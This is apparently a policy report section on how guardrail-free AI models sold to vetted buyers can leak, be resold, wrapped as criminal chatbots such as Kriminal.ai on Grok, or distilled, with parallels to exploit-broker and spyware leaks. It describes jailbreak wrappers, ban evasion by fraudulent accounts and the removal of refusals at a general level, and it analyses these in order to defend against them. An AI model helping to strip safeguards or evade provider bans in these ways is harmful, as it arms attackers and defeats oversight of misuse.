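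Zero retention doesn't completely rule out monitoring. A seller could screen each request in memory and save only a verdict, such as "possible malware", against the account. Several such verdicts in a week would give the seller a reason to call the customer. This screening would miss an attacker who splits the work into harmless-looking pieces, but it would preserve most of the privacy that honest customers want. Abliteration.ai hasn't announced any screening of this kind for hacking.

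### Customer-run logs, complaints and payment

Abliteration.ai says customers should keep the records themselves. Its Policy Gateway can send a log of decisions to the customer's security software. A testing firm can also create a separate project and key for each client, limit how much each employee uses, and revoke one key without affecting the others. *Customer-Controlled AI Access for Authorized Government Missions* describes logs, available to agencies, that record the key and policy version used for each request.

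An honest firm could use these tools to catch an employee who works outside an agreed test. But the seller leaves the only evidence with the customer, so a malicious customer can delete it or never turn on the logging.

The company also says that it investigates abuse and can suspend accounts that break its terms. But it needs a complaint first, and the victim of a cyberattack seldom knows which model the attacker used. If someone complains, the company has to use request times and token counts to match the complaint to an account. It can then close the account, but without identity checks it may not notice when the same person opens another. Payment details could make this a little easier to spot. Suspension is probably a real threat only to careless customers, such as those who boast about an attack in public.

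Payment also creates a conflict of interest. A seller earns money from each customer it approves, while most of the harm from a bad approval falls on other people. In the illustrative example, the seller refuses 107 of 1,000 applicants, losing whatever they would have paid, to keep out 8 people whose victims it may never hear about.

Developers face this temptation too, but it is weaker. An applicant whom Anthropic or OpenAI rejects can keep using the company's standard models, and will often keep paying for them, whereas a company that sells only guardrail-free models loses any customer it rejects.

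Unlike a cheap monthly plan, a large private contract would easily pay for a proper investigation of the customer. It would also make the seller much more reluctant to act on the findings.

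## How can a restricted model leak or be resold?

If a seller delivers a model's weights, one careless or dishonest customer can leak or resell them, and the seller probably can't regain control. Hosted access stops customers from copying the weights, but they can still share an account, resell the model's answers or use them to train another model.

No leak from a private seller of guardrail-free models appears to have been publicly reported. That isn't very reassuring, because few such sellers are known and one that had a leak would have good reasons to keep quiet. The available evidence instead comes from AI developers that limited a model to approved recipients, and from people who resold access to ordinary commercial models.

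| Route | Does hosted access prevent it? | Can the seller reverse it? | Documented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recipient passes on the weights | Yes | No | Meta's LLaMA (2023), a Mistral model (2024) |
| An insider at the seller or its contractor misuses their access | No | Yes if the insider shared a login, no if they copied the weights | Claude Mythos Preview (2026), through a contractor |
| A user shares or resells an account, or a thief steals it | No | Yes, once the seller notices | Services reselling access to Claude |
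| A customer builds a product on the service and sells it to others | No | Yes, once the seller notices | Kriminal.ai, built on Grok |
| Someone trains another model on the answers | No | No | Alibaba and other Chinese developers, according to Anthropic |

### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language model to researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that these researchers had to request access and agree to a non-commercial licence. A week later, someone had posted a BitTorrent link to the full model on the forum 4chan. BitTorrent users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central server to shut down.

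LLaMA was fairly close to a guardrail-free model. In a U.S. Senate letter (2023) to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley gave the example that LLaMA would write a note asking someone for money while pretending to be their son, which ChatGPT declined to write. The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered hosted access instead. They argued that Meta should have expected the leak, given how little protection it had built into the release. This seems fair, since a licence does nothing to stop someone willing to break it anonymously.

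In its *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023), Meta asked the code-hosting site GitHub to remove a repository (a project's page and files) that Meta said was hosting the model or helping people download it. GitHub applied the notice to that repository and all the copies users had made of it, 403 in total. But this affected only one website, and in June the senators still described the model's availability as "unrestrained".

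The second leak came from a customer's employee. Around 28 January 2024, an anonymous user posted a strong new language model on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral AI, then confirmed that it was his company's and blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", according to VentureBeat. Mistral had built the model from Meta's Llama 2 so that it could quickly start working with a few selected customers. The leaked copy was compressed and watermarked.

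Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but he didn't demand that Hugging Face remove the file, which was still up when VentureBeat published its article. Mistral could be relaxed about the leak because the model was old and the company had moved on from it. A firm that had supplied a guardrail-free model to a police force would presumably be more concerned, but it wouldn't have any better way of getting the file back.

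These two cases show that a leak can come from a recipient the developer had approved, and that it can happen within days. They don't show how often such leaks happen, because people remember these releases for having leaked.

### What happens to a model after it gets out

The best evidence on how guardrail-free models spread is 10a Labs' September 2026 study, *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. It covers models that their makers published deliberately, but its account of what happens after release also applies to unauthorised releases.

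10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 43 terms that strongly suggest a guardrail-free model and 12 that suggest one only in context. It also went through everything that 15 prolific producers had published. This turned up 17,727 candidate repositories, and OpenAI's GPT-5, which the researchers used to categorize them, classed 12,360 as connected with removing guardrails. These included 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed redistributions, which are copies shrunk to run on ordinary computers. The rest were training datasets and blends of several models.

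That is an average of 2.4 compressed copies per original. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each, while the other originals averaged fewer than two.

Three accounts made 52% of all the compressed redistributions, and the largest made 2,905. That account takes requests from the public and runs a partly automated process, so a model's maker doesn't have to do anything for copies to appear. The second-largest account has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with the 936 copies it had published, but 10a Labs reports that downstream copies of them persist.

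Venice.ai's commissioned model went through the same process. 10a Labs found 73 redistributions of it on Hugging Face. Venice.ai had openly published the weights, so nobody breached anything, but a leaked commercial model could spread the same way if enough people wanted it.

Compressed copies matter because most people can't run a full-sized model. 10a Labs also found 1,643 public applications on GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model, and a quarter of them were explicitly malicious. Of these applications, 43% mentioned Ollama, a service that makes compressed models easy to install, while only 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. A leaked model that needs a rack of expensive processors would probably reach far fewer people until someone compressed it.

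The study doesn't cover private copies or most other hosting sites, so it probably understates how hard a popular model is to remove. It also counts repositories, several of which can contain the same model.

Hosts can take models down, but they do so inconsistently. Stokel-Walker reports that in early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 marketed for offensive hacking. The same creator still had several other unrestricted models on the site in November. Hugging Face didn't explain why it had removed only one.

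### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest 2026 case involves Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to invited defenders. The Next Web, citing a Bloomberg report of 21 April, says a small group in a private Discord chat got access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. The group had apparently guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic names its other models.

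In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) adds that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group also used information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a startup that helps train AI models. Its members reportedly used Mythos regularly for about two weeks, though not for cyberattacks.

The members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which is strong evidence that they had access. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. In PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*, the company says it had found no evidence that the activity went beyond those systems. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the investigation's findings.

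David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the incident "was bound to happen". About 40 companies had access at the time, which Lindner thought meant thousands of people, and each additional person made a leak more likely. Lindner also inferred that China must already have gained access. This is a guess, but defenders could reasonably plan for it.

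The weakness in these reports was a supplier, which customer vetting doesn't cover. Nothing in the reports suggests that Anthropic chose its invited customers badly. A private seller that rents servers or hires contractors has the same problem, probably with fewer people to watch its suppliers.

The damage was limited because Anthropic hosts the model. The group could use Mythos but, as far as anyone has reported, didn't get the weights, so Anthropic could end the access once it found out. An insider with access to the weights is more dangerous, because hosting doesn't stop a seller's own engineer from copying them. An insider has already done something similar with exploits.

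### Shared, stolen and resold accounts

People who can't get their own account often buy access to someone else's. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes proxy services that open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, then sell access to customers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. More than a dozen unrelated customers used one such account to exchange tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days.

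Criminals also steal access from legitimate customers. In one group of break-ins, attackers stole a victim's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. To the provider, that traffic appeared to come from a customer that had passed whatever checks applied.

People can regain access to a model after their accounts are closed. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform had been sending requests through a zero-retention service, which hid their content, and its users kept reaching Claude through that service after the ban.

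The same could easily happen to a seller of guardrail-free models, especially one that, like Abliteration.ai, skips identity checks and keeps no prompts.

Resale also undermines the privacy promises made to customers. Anthropic says that proxy operators often save their users' conversations without telling them, and that some sell the transcripts to AI developers. A seller's zero-retention policy doesn't bind a reseller, so a penetration tester who buys through a reseller needs a separate promise from it and some reason to believe that promise.

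### Kriminal.ai and other products built on hosted models

A customer can also put a new name on someone else's model and sell it as a separate product. Kriminal.ai, the chatbot marketed to cybercriminals, is a well-documented example. Its sellers falsely told members of a cybercrime network that it was not "a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API".

ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* traced the chatbot service Kriminal.ai to xAI's Grok in two ways. Researchers first read the code that the service's website sends to every visitor's browser. It listed the outside companies the service paid, with links to their billing pages, and named Grok as the main model for all chats. The researchers then asked the chatbot to drop its persona and say which model it was, and it answered that it was Grok 4.

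A chatbot's description of itself is weak evidence, and the code listed versions of Grok 3, which doesn't match the version suggested by the chatbot. Both methods still point to xAI, and the code alone would be fairly convincing. The evidence for Anthropic's Claude is weaker. The code lists it as an option for long documents, but Todd notes that the chatbot didn't confirm this and the code doesn't show how Kriminal.ai got access. The service reached models from Meta and Mistral through OpenRouter, which passes requests to many different models.

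Paid plans cost between $12.99 and $99 a month. Kriminal.ai claimed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages sent. Even if both numbers are true, the average is only about eight messages per user, so the business may be much smaller than its website suggests.

ThreatDown argues that such a service is hard to shut down because each supplier sees only its own part. The payment company, for example, can see a payment but not what it bought. This is mostly right, but xAI is in a stronger position than the others because it supplies the main model and can see the requests. It also has clear grounds to act. SiliconANGLE reports that Grok's acceptable use policy bans jailbreaking and reselling outputs, but that neither xAI nor Anthropic had said publicly whether it had acted against the accounts involved. If Kriminal.ai lost access to Grok, it would need a new account or a new model, which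 might take only a few days to find.

The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes a similar earlier tool, also built on Grok, that a seller advertised on a criminal forum in February 2025.

Reselling a guardrail-free model would be even easier than reselling one with guardrails, because the reseller wouldn't need to add jailbreak instructions to every request, as Kriminal.ai does. 10a Labs found 77 GitHub repositories that used Venice.ai's service or its commissioned model, and at least one was a clone of WormGPT, an earlier chatbot for criminals.

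Large companies have also disguised other firms' models, according to Anthropic. It says that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to secretly send Claude almost 300,000 customer requests over ten days, and showed customers Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's. This exposed customers' data to a company they didn't know they were dealing with.

### Training another model on the answers

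Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually a stronger one. Developers commonly distill their own models, but a developer can also covertly distill a competitor's model to copy some of what it can do without access to its weights.

Anthropic says that operators affiliated with Alibaba ran the largest such campaign it has measured, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At the campaign's peak, the operators ran nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, they quickly moved their traffic to another.

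Anthropic competes with these companies and wants governments to act against them, so its account isn't neutral. But US agencies have made similar accusations. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency jointly accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from US models since 2024. CyberScoop quotes the agencies' advisory as calling distillation "the core" of the companies' AI development strategy.

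A copy made this way doesn't inherit the original's guardrails. Anthropic states that Claude's safeguards don't transfer to a distilled model. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a related complaint in an April memo, described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He was concerned about guardrails that keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", which are different from guardrails that make a model refuse to write malware.

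Restricting a model seems to help prevent distillation. Anthropic says it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. It also says that Z.AI first targeted the hacking skills of Fable 5, then gave up because the model's cybersecurity safeguards spoiled the results. Z.AI's staff switched to an older Claude model and to another American developer's best model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. A guardrail-free model has no such safeguards to interfere with distillation.

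However, few people would bother to distil most of the models that private sellers offer. Someone who wants a copy of Abliteration.ai's version of GLM-5.3 can download GLM-5.3 and remove the refusals, which is far cheaper than collecting millions of answers. Distillation would make sense only if the seller had added something valuable, such as training on a private collection of exploits. The seller could then prevent further copying by ending the customer's access, but the customer would still have the model it had already trained.

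### The chance of at least one leak

A seller that delivers a model's weights needs every customer to keep them safe. Nobody has measured how often customers leak models, so the following example is illustrative.

Suppose 20 customers have the weights, and each has a 2% chance of leaking them in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that none leaks them that year is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 33%. In general, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*), where *p* is the yearly chance for each customer, *n* the number of customers and *t* the number of years.

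| Yearly chance per customer (illustrative) | 20 customers, one year | 50 customers, one year | 20 customers, three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% | 22% | 26% |
| 2% | 33% | 64% | 70% |
| 5% | 64% | 92% | 95% |

Even a 2% risk per customer adds up quickly as a seller takes on more customers. To keep the yearly chance of any leak below 5% with 20 customers, the seller would need each customer's risk to be about 0.26%, or roughly one leak in 390 years. It is hard to see how any vetting process could establish that a customer's risk is that low.

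The independence assumption probably makes the result somewhat too high. If several customers use the same contractor or the same faulty software, their leaks will tend to happen together, so there will be more years with several leaks but also more with none. But 2% may be too low for a customer with hundreds of employees who can access the file. The two real leaks don't help determine the number because they give no information about the releases that stayed private.

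With hosted access, the same calculation could describe the chance that at least one customer misuses or shares an account, but the seller can close that account and keep the other 19 customers. If the weights leak, anyone who finds the file has the model, and the seller's vetting no longer limits who can use it.

### Which countermeasures prevent a leak, and which only help trace it?

Keeping the model on the seller's servers is the most reliable way to stop customers from copying it. But many of the customers who most want a private model also want to run it themselves, so a seller that insists on hosting it will lose some of them.

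Specialised hardware might eventually offer a compromise. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a system from OPAQUE, a company that sells secure computing. The customer receives the weights in encrypted form. Each time the customer starts the model, a separate service releases the decryption key only after the customer's machine proves that it is an approved type running approved software. The seller can later withdraw access, which it can't do with an ordinary file.

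OPAQUE says it has run this exchange on real Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware. The public demonstration is much less convincing because it uses made-up evidence and a placeholder key, and skips the cryptographic check on the graphics processor. The main weakness is physical attack. Researchers have shown that attackers can extract secrets from chips of this kind, and a customer who owns the machine has plenty of time to try. The system can't distinguish a stolen key from an authorised one. Customers on isolated networks would also have trouble contacting an outside service for the key, and the seller would have trouble cutting them off.

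Even if the hardware works perfectly, it protects only the weights. An approved customer could still let outsiders use the machine, or collect the model's answers to train another model.

Marking each copy is cheaper, but it doesn't prevent anything directly. The seller trains a hidden behaviour into the model, so that a secret prompt produces a distinctive reply. If every customer's copy has a different secret, the seller can test a leaked model and work out whose copy it was. The mark has to survive whatever the leaker does to the file, and published tests on this are mixed:

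- **Fine-tuning.** *KinGuard* (2026) found that further training completely erased one earlier kind of mark and made another unreliable. Its own marks held up better. Most of the marked models in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) also kept their marks after further training.
- **Compression.** Marks in *Prompt2Fingerprint* and *FPEdit* (2025) survived the kind of shrinking that redistributors routinely do.
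- **Merging.** Someone can dilute a mark by blending the leaked model with a clean one. *FPEdit* found that most marks survived less often as the share of the clean model rose, while *KinGuard* reported that its marks survived almost every time.
- **Collusion.** Two or more customers can average their copies so that no single mark stands out. *BlackCATT* (2026) found that simple marks could identify a lone leaker but failed against a group. A method designed for collusion usually worked against groups of up to three or four, in tests on small image-recognition models.

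Researchers ran most of these tests on their own methods, and a determined attacker may find stronger attacks than the ones they tried. Even a working mark identifies only the customer whose copy leaked, not which employee copied the file or whether an outsider stole it.

The Mistral case shows the limits of watermarking, since the leaked copy had a watermark and the model still remained public. Mensch knew that the copy came from a customer's employee, but he didn't say whether he had learned this from the watermark.

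A seller can enforce contract penalties only if it can trace a leak to a particular customer. A large penalty combined with a reliable mark might make an established company more careful with its copy, but it would do little to deter a front company or an employee who doesn't expect to get caught.

| Measure | Does it stop a customer from copying the weights? | Does it help trace a leak? | What it leaves open |
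|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access only | Yes | Somewhat, through account records | Shared accounts, resale, distillation, insiders at the seller |
| Encrypted weights on approved hardware | Probably, unless the customer attacks the chip | Not by itself | Physical attacks, shared use, distillation |
| A different mark in each copy | No, though it may deter some customers | Yes, if the mark survives | Removal, collusion, theft from an honest customer |
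| Contract penalties | No, though they may deter customers with assets | No | Anonymous leakers, front companies |

A seller that has to deliver ordinary, unencrypted weights can take two fairly simple precautions, marking every copy and selling to very few customers. In the illustrative example, cutting the number of customers from 20 to five would reduce the yearly chance of a leak from 33% to about 10% without any new technology, but the seller would give up three-quarters of its customers.

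## What happened when exploits were sold only to approved buyers?

Companies that sell exploits have long protected them by selling to few customers, but some very valuable exploits have still reached people no careful seller would have approved. In the best-documented case, an executive at an American defence contractor stole hacking tools meant only for the US government and selected allies, and sold them to a Russian broker. In another, a kit for breaking into iPhones was found first with a surveillance company's customer, then with suspected Russian spies, and finally with thieves looking for cryptocurrency.

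Exploit sellers make much the same promise as a private seller of guardrail-free models, so these cases are a reasonable test of it. The cases can't show how often restricted exploits leak, because the trade is secret and an exploit that stays with its approved buyer rarely makes the news.

### How exploit brokers work

The most valuable exploits use a "zero-day", a software flaw for which no patch exists, usually because the software's maker doesn't know about it. A researcher who finds one can report it to the maker, sometimes for a reward, or sell it to an exploit broker. The broker tests the exploit and resells it, mostly to police and intelligence agencies that want to get into someone's phone or computer. If the maker learns of the flaw, it can issue a patch that stops the exploit from working on every device where the patch is installed.

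Exploit contracts often spread out the payments because buyers don't want to pay the full price for something that may stop working next week. The American broker Zerodium told researchers that it would check each submission within a week and then pay in one or more instalments, by bank transfer or cryptocurrency.

Exclusivity is worth money because every additional user is another chance that a victim or a security company will capture the exploit and report it. SecurityWeek reported that when Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates, raised its prices in 2024, it offered its top rates for complete exploits or "previously unreported, exclusive capabilities".

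Brokers advertise what they pay researchers, but not what they charge governments:

| Broker | Published payments to researchers | Stated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Zerodium (US) | $2,500 to $2.5 million | A "very limited number" of eligible government institutions |
| Crowdfense (UAE) | $10,000 to $9 million | Institutions in countries that respect human rights |
| Operation Zero (Russia) | $200,000 to $20 million for some phone exploits | Countries outside NATO |

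Buyers pay the most for a complete method of taking over a phone. In 2024, Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits and up to $5 million for Android exploits, according to SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program*.

### What the brokers promised about their customers

Zerodium made the simplest promise. In a description of its service reproduced by cur.at, the company said it sold directly to a few government institutions and had no resellers. Because it kept its customers' names secret, outsiders had no good way to check whether it followed this rule. It closed in 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Zerodium*.

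In CyberScoop's *The zero-day industry tries ‘transparency’ in Dubai*, Crowdfense's director, Andrea Zapparoli Manzoni, said the company dealt only with countries that had a record of respecting human rights. He said it wouldn't sell to dictatorships or anywhere in Asia, and that it tried to avoid countries in revolution or civil war. CyberScoop pointed out that these were odd rules for a company in the UAE, an undemocratic Asian country that had used zero-day exploits to spy on the human rights activist Ahmed Mansoor. The blog Intelligence Online had also reported that the UAE and Saudi governments were backing Crowdfense. Manzoni would say only that the money came from a pool of international investors.

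Manzoni also admitted that Crowdfense couldn't know how customers used its tools, because of the nature of their work. He thought vetting was easier for a company that supported narrow operations, such as police stings, than for one that sold mass surveillance. That may be true, but an agency can use the same phone exploit on a drug trafficker or a journalist without the broker knowing.

Operation Zero has also said it will sell only to customers from non-NATO countries, according to the US Treasury's sanctions announcement, which the forum user digicat reposted as *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network*. That rule excludes customers from the United States, Britain and Canada but allows sales to Russia's own intelligence agencies. The phrase "approved buyers" therefore means very little until the seller explains whom it approves and why.

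### The theft from Trenchant

Trenchant, a unit of the defence contractor L3Harris, develops exploits for the US government and a few close allies. Its general manager, Peter Williams, had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, the counterpart to the US National Security Agency.

Williams began selling Trenchant's tools in April 2022, when he contacted Operation Zero under the name "John Taylor". Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) uses court papers to describe the deals. The first contract was worth about $240,000, and another, in December 2023, was worth about $2 million. Operation Zero generally paid once it had confirmed the code worked, and promised further payments if it kept working. In one deal, Williams agreed to provide at least three months of support for $10,000 a month.

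Trenchant kept its sensitive code on a network with no internet connection, but Williams had legitimate access to it. He copied files to a portable drive in the company's Washington and Sydney offices, moved them to a personal computer, and removed anything that could identify him or Trenchant before sending them on.

In October 2024, Trenchant learned that a foreign broker had part of one of its products. The company put Williams in charge of an internal investigation, which concluded that nobody had broken into the secure network. Trenchant fired one of Williams's subordinates, who denies leaking anything. Williams kept selling, and in June 2025 he signed a $500,000 contract and delivered the code, days before he met the FBI to discuss the theft. He confessed later that summer, when agents confronted him with evidence.

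Williams told the FBI he had recognised that a broker in South Korea was using code he had written and sold to the Russian buyer. He sold at least one more tool after discovering this. The Treasury says Operation Zero sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", whom it doesn't identify.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026) reports that Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets and admitted taking eight exploit components over three years. On 24 February 2026, a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release. He also had to forfeit $1.3 million, cryptocurrency, a house, watches and jewellery. His contracts had promised more than $4 million, but the court papers confirm only that he received over $1.3 million.

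The size of the loss is less certain. Williams admitted costing his employer $35 million, but that figure appears to come from his own estimate for just two of the tools. Prosecutors wanted him to repay the full amount. Zero Day reported that the court later ordered him to pay Trenchant and L3Harris $10 million. The companies' evidence about the damage is under seal.

His lawyer argued that the tools were commercial products, not classified ones, and that prosecutors had no evidence he knew or intended that the tools would reach the Russian government. The second point is hard to believe, because the Justice Department says the buyer openly advertised that government as a customer.

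On the day of the sentence, the Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk, and five associated people and companies. The sanctions freeze any property they have in the United States and generally ban Americans from dealing with them. OFAC's *Cyber-related Designations; CAATSA* (2026), the Treasury's official sanctions listing, includes two companies with addresses in Dubai: Special Technology Services, which belongs to Zelenyuk's network, and a separate exploit broker. The State Department also sanctioned Zelenyuk and two of his companies, using a law against trade secret theft for the first time.

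Another person on the list, Oleg Kucherov, had worked with Operation Zero and is a suspected member of Trickbot, a gang behind ransomware attacks on American hospitals. The Treasury doesn't say that Trickbot received any of the stolen tools. But the connection suggests that a broker that courts intelligence agencies may also have criminal contacts.

Nothing in the public record suggests that any of Trenchant's government customers leaked anything. The company may have chosen all its customers well, but one of its own employees, Williams, stole its tools. A background check would probably not have prevented this, because Williams had spent years in an intelligence agency. A good salary didn't prevent it either, since prosecutors say he earned over $2.25 million from Trenchant in the years he was stealing from it.

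### The spread of the Coruna iPhone kit

Coruna is a kit of 23 exploits that can take over iPhones running software released from September 2019 to December 2023. An attacker puts it on a website. When someone visits on an iPhone, the kit detects the phone's model and software version, then selects the exploits that work on it.

In Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026), Google's security researchers describe three separate users during 2025:

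| When Google saw it | Who used it | Against whom |
|---|---|---|
| February | A customer of an unnamed surveillance company | Selected targets |
| Summer | A suspected Russian espionage group | Selected visitors to hacked Ukrainian websites |
| End of year | A criminal group operating from China | Any iPhone user who visited its fake finance websites |

The criminals had added software that searched the phone for bank details and recovery phrases, the lists of words that unlock a cryptocurrency wallet. It could also steal from at least a dozen wallet apps. The security company iVerify called this the first observed mass attack on iPhones, according to The Hacker News' *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Uses 23 Exploits* (2026). Apple had previously said that the only system-level iPhone attacks it saw came from spyware that cost millions to develop and was used against very few people.

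Google says it is "unclear" how the kit got from one user to the next, but suggests there is an active market in second-hand exploits. The surveillance company might have sold the kit twice, a customer might have resold it, or someone might have stolen it. The criminals once deployed a debug version, a working copy that still contained the developers' internal names for the exploits. This makes it less likely that they copied the kit from a website that used it. They probably got it, directly or through others, from someone with access to the original files.

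Researchers have also had to infer the kit's origin. Google found comments in the code written in native English. iVerify saw similarities to earlier tools from groups affiliated with the US government. The strongest technical evidence is in Kaspersky's *Coruna* (2026), which compares the kit with Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that the Russian security company had discovered on iPhones in its own offices. One of Coruna's five kernel exploits, which attack the core of the phone's operating system, is an updated version of one from that campaign. The other four are built on the same underlying code. Kaspersky is confident that the same author wrote the kernel exploits in both, and this conclusion seems well supported.

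But a shared author doesn't establish that the same people ran both operations, and neither Google's nor Kaspersky's analysis names the maker. Coruna spread while Operation Zero was buying from Williams, but neither analysis establishes a link between the two cases.

In January 2024, Apple fixed the browser flaw that Coruna needed to get into the newest phones it could attack. Google first saw the kit more than a year later, so all three groups were attacking people who hadn't updated their phones. An exploit that no longer works on current phones is worth much less to a spy agency, so its holder has less reason to keep it from spreading. It may still be worth a lot to a thief, who can target anyone with an outdated phone.

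A second iPhone exploit kit, DarkSword, suggests that Coruna wasn't an isolated case. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that several surveillance companies and suspected state groups have used DarkSword since at least November 2025 against targets in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. The suspected Russian group that used Coruna later adopted it too.

### How exploits differ from models

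Unlike a leaked guardrail-free model, an exploit relies on a flaw that someone can fix. Apple can't take Coruna away from the people who have it, but its updates protect any phone that installs them. No update can disable a leaked model, so defenders have to address each problem it causes separately, for example by patching the flaws it finds or filtering the scam messages it writes.

A patch doesn't make an exploit useless, though. Attackers were still compromising victims with Coruna almost two years after the fix, and Google warns that attackers can reuse its techniques with newly discovered flaws. A leaked model loses value too. It will work as well in five years as it does today, but much better models will probably be free to download by then.

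Buyers of guardrail-free models have less reason to keep them secret than buyers of exploits do. A spy agency that shares a zero-day risks losing it, but a company loses almost nothing if anyone other than a competitor has a copy of its model. Private sellers of models therefore can't count on their customers' self-interest to prevent sharing, and have to rely on contracts and good faith.

Guardrail-free models are less likely to be stolen, however, because they would sell for less. Williams could get $2 million for one stolen tool because the buyer couldn't easily find another. Removing a model's refusals is cheap, and volunteers give such models away, so few people would risk prison to steal one. This may be the main reason no comparable theft from a private seller of guardrail-free models has come to light, though such sellers are also few and new.

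The same free models limit the damage from a leak. Criminals who got Coruna gained an ability they could hardly have built themselves, but if they got an ordinary abliterated model from a private seller, they would gain roughly what they could already download. A leak would be more serious if the model had something scarce in it, such as training on a private collection of exploits or weights stolen from a leading closed developer. A thief could sell such a model for a high price, and nobody could patch it afterwards.

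Models also have many more uses than exploit kits. Coruna works only on certain versions of one company's phones, while a capable guardrail-free model can write malware for many systems, draft fraudulent messages in dozens of languages, and help with tasks unrelated to computers. A leak is therefore harder to assess, because the seller can't list everything a stranger might do with the model. However, an exploit kit is ready to use, while a model may give answers that are wrong or don't work.

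### What still applies to private model sales

The lesson that applies best to AI models is that a seller has to worry about its own staff as much as its customers. Williams needed only legitimate access and a portable drive to steal Trenchant's exploits, and a model's weights are also files that staff could copy, even when the seller hosts them. A seller can limit how many people have access to the weights, require two of them to approve any copy, and log what they do. It should also have an outsider investigate any leak. Williams himself oversaw Trenchant's inquiry, which might have gone better under someone else.

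Resale is the other problem that applies almost unchanged to AI models. Trenchant's code went to a Russian broker and then apparently to a South Korean one, and each sale moved it further from anyone who had made promises to Trenchant. A seller's promise to deal only with approved buyers covers the first sale, but does little to prevent resale once the weights have been delivered. A customer that is under financial pressure or has an outdated model has little to lose by reselling. Mistral's relaxed reaction when one of its old models leaked in 2024 suggests that sellers may not guard old versions very carefully either.

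Exploits often need repairs when the target software changes, so brokers can punish customers who break the rules by withholding support. Sellers of model weights mostly lack this influence because a delivered model keeps working without their help. Sellers who host the model have more influence than brokers because they can cut off access. Crowdfense's director said his company couldn't know how customers used its tools, but a company that hosts a model can usually monitor its use if it chooses to.

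The exploit trade is much weaker evidence that vetting customers doesn't work. The Trenchant leak didn't come through a customer. Coruna's first known user was a surveillance company's customer, but nobody has shown publicly how well the company vetted that customer, if at all. Commercial spyware is a better test, because investigators have repeatedly caught approved government customers misusing it.

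## What happened when spyware was sold only to governments?

Commercial spyware is surveillance software that companies sell mainly to police and intelligence agencies. Once on a phone, it can copy messages, photos and location data, and often turn on the microphone. Its makers promise to sell only to governments, review a government's human rights record before the sale, and cut off customers who abuse the product. As far as anyone can tell, they sold almost entirely to governments, but some of those governments used the software on journalists, activists and opposition politicians. Outsiders found nearly all the known abuse, often by examining victims' phones.

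### Hacking Team's leaked customer list

Hacking Team, a company in Milan, said it sold only to governments and turned away any that the European Union, the United States, the United Nations or NATO had blacklisted. It also said it watched the news for signs of abuse, because it couldn't see whom its customers targeted. Outsiders had little way of checking these claims until July 2015, when a hacker published about 400 gigabytes of the company's emails, invoices and code.

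Hacking Team's files listed customers in Ethiopia, Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Sudan. In one invoice, the company billed Sudan's intelligence service €480,000, although the UN had an arms embargo on the country's Darfur region. Citizen Lab, a research institute at the University of Toronto, had already identified many of the customers by scanning the internet for the company's servers, but Hacking Team wouldn't confirm them.

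In 2014, Citizen Lab found Hacking Team's software in attacks on Ethiopian journalists working abroad. Leaked emails show that the company suspended its Ethiopian customer in 2015, after a second Citizen Lab report, and then began discussing a new contract with it. The suspension doesn't seem to have been meant to be permanent.

Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, so the company needed permission for each sale outside Europe. A new owner bought the business in 2019 and turned it into Memento Labs, which kept making spyware. In October 2025, Kaspersky linked a group that used Memento's Dante spyware to attacks on organisations in Russia and Belarus. Memento's chief executive confirmed that the spyware was Memento's and blamed a government customer.

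### How NSO Group chose its customers

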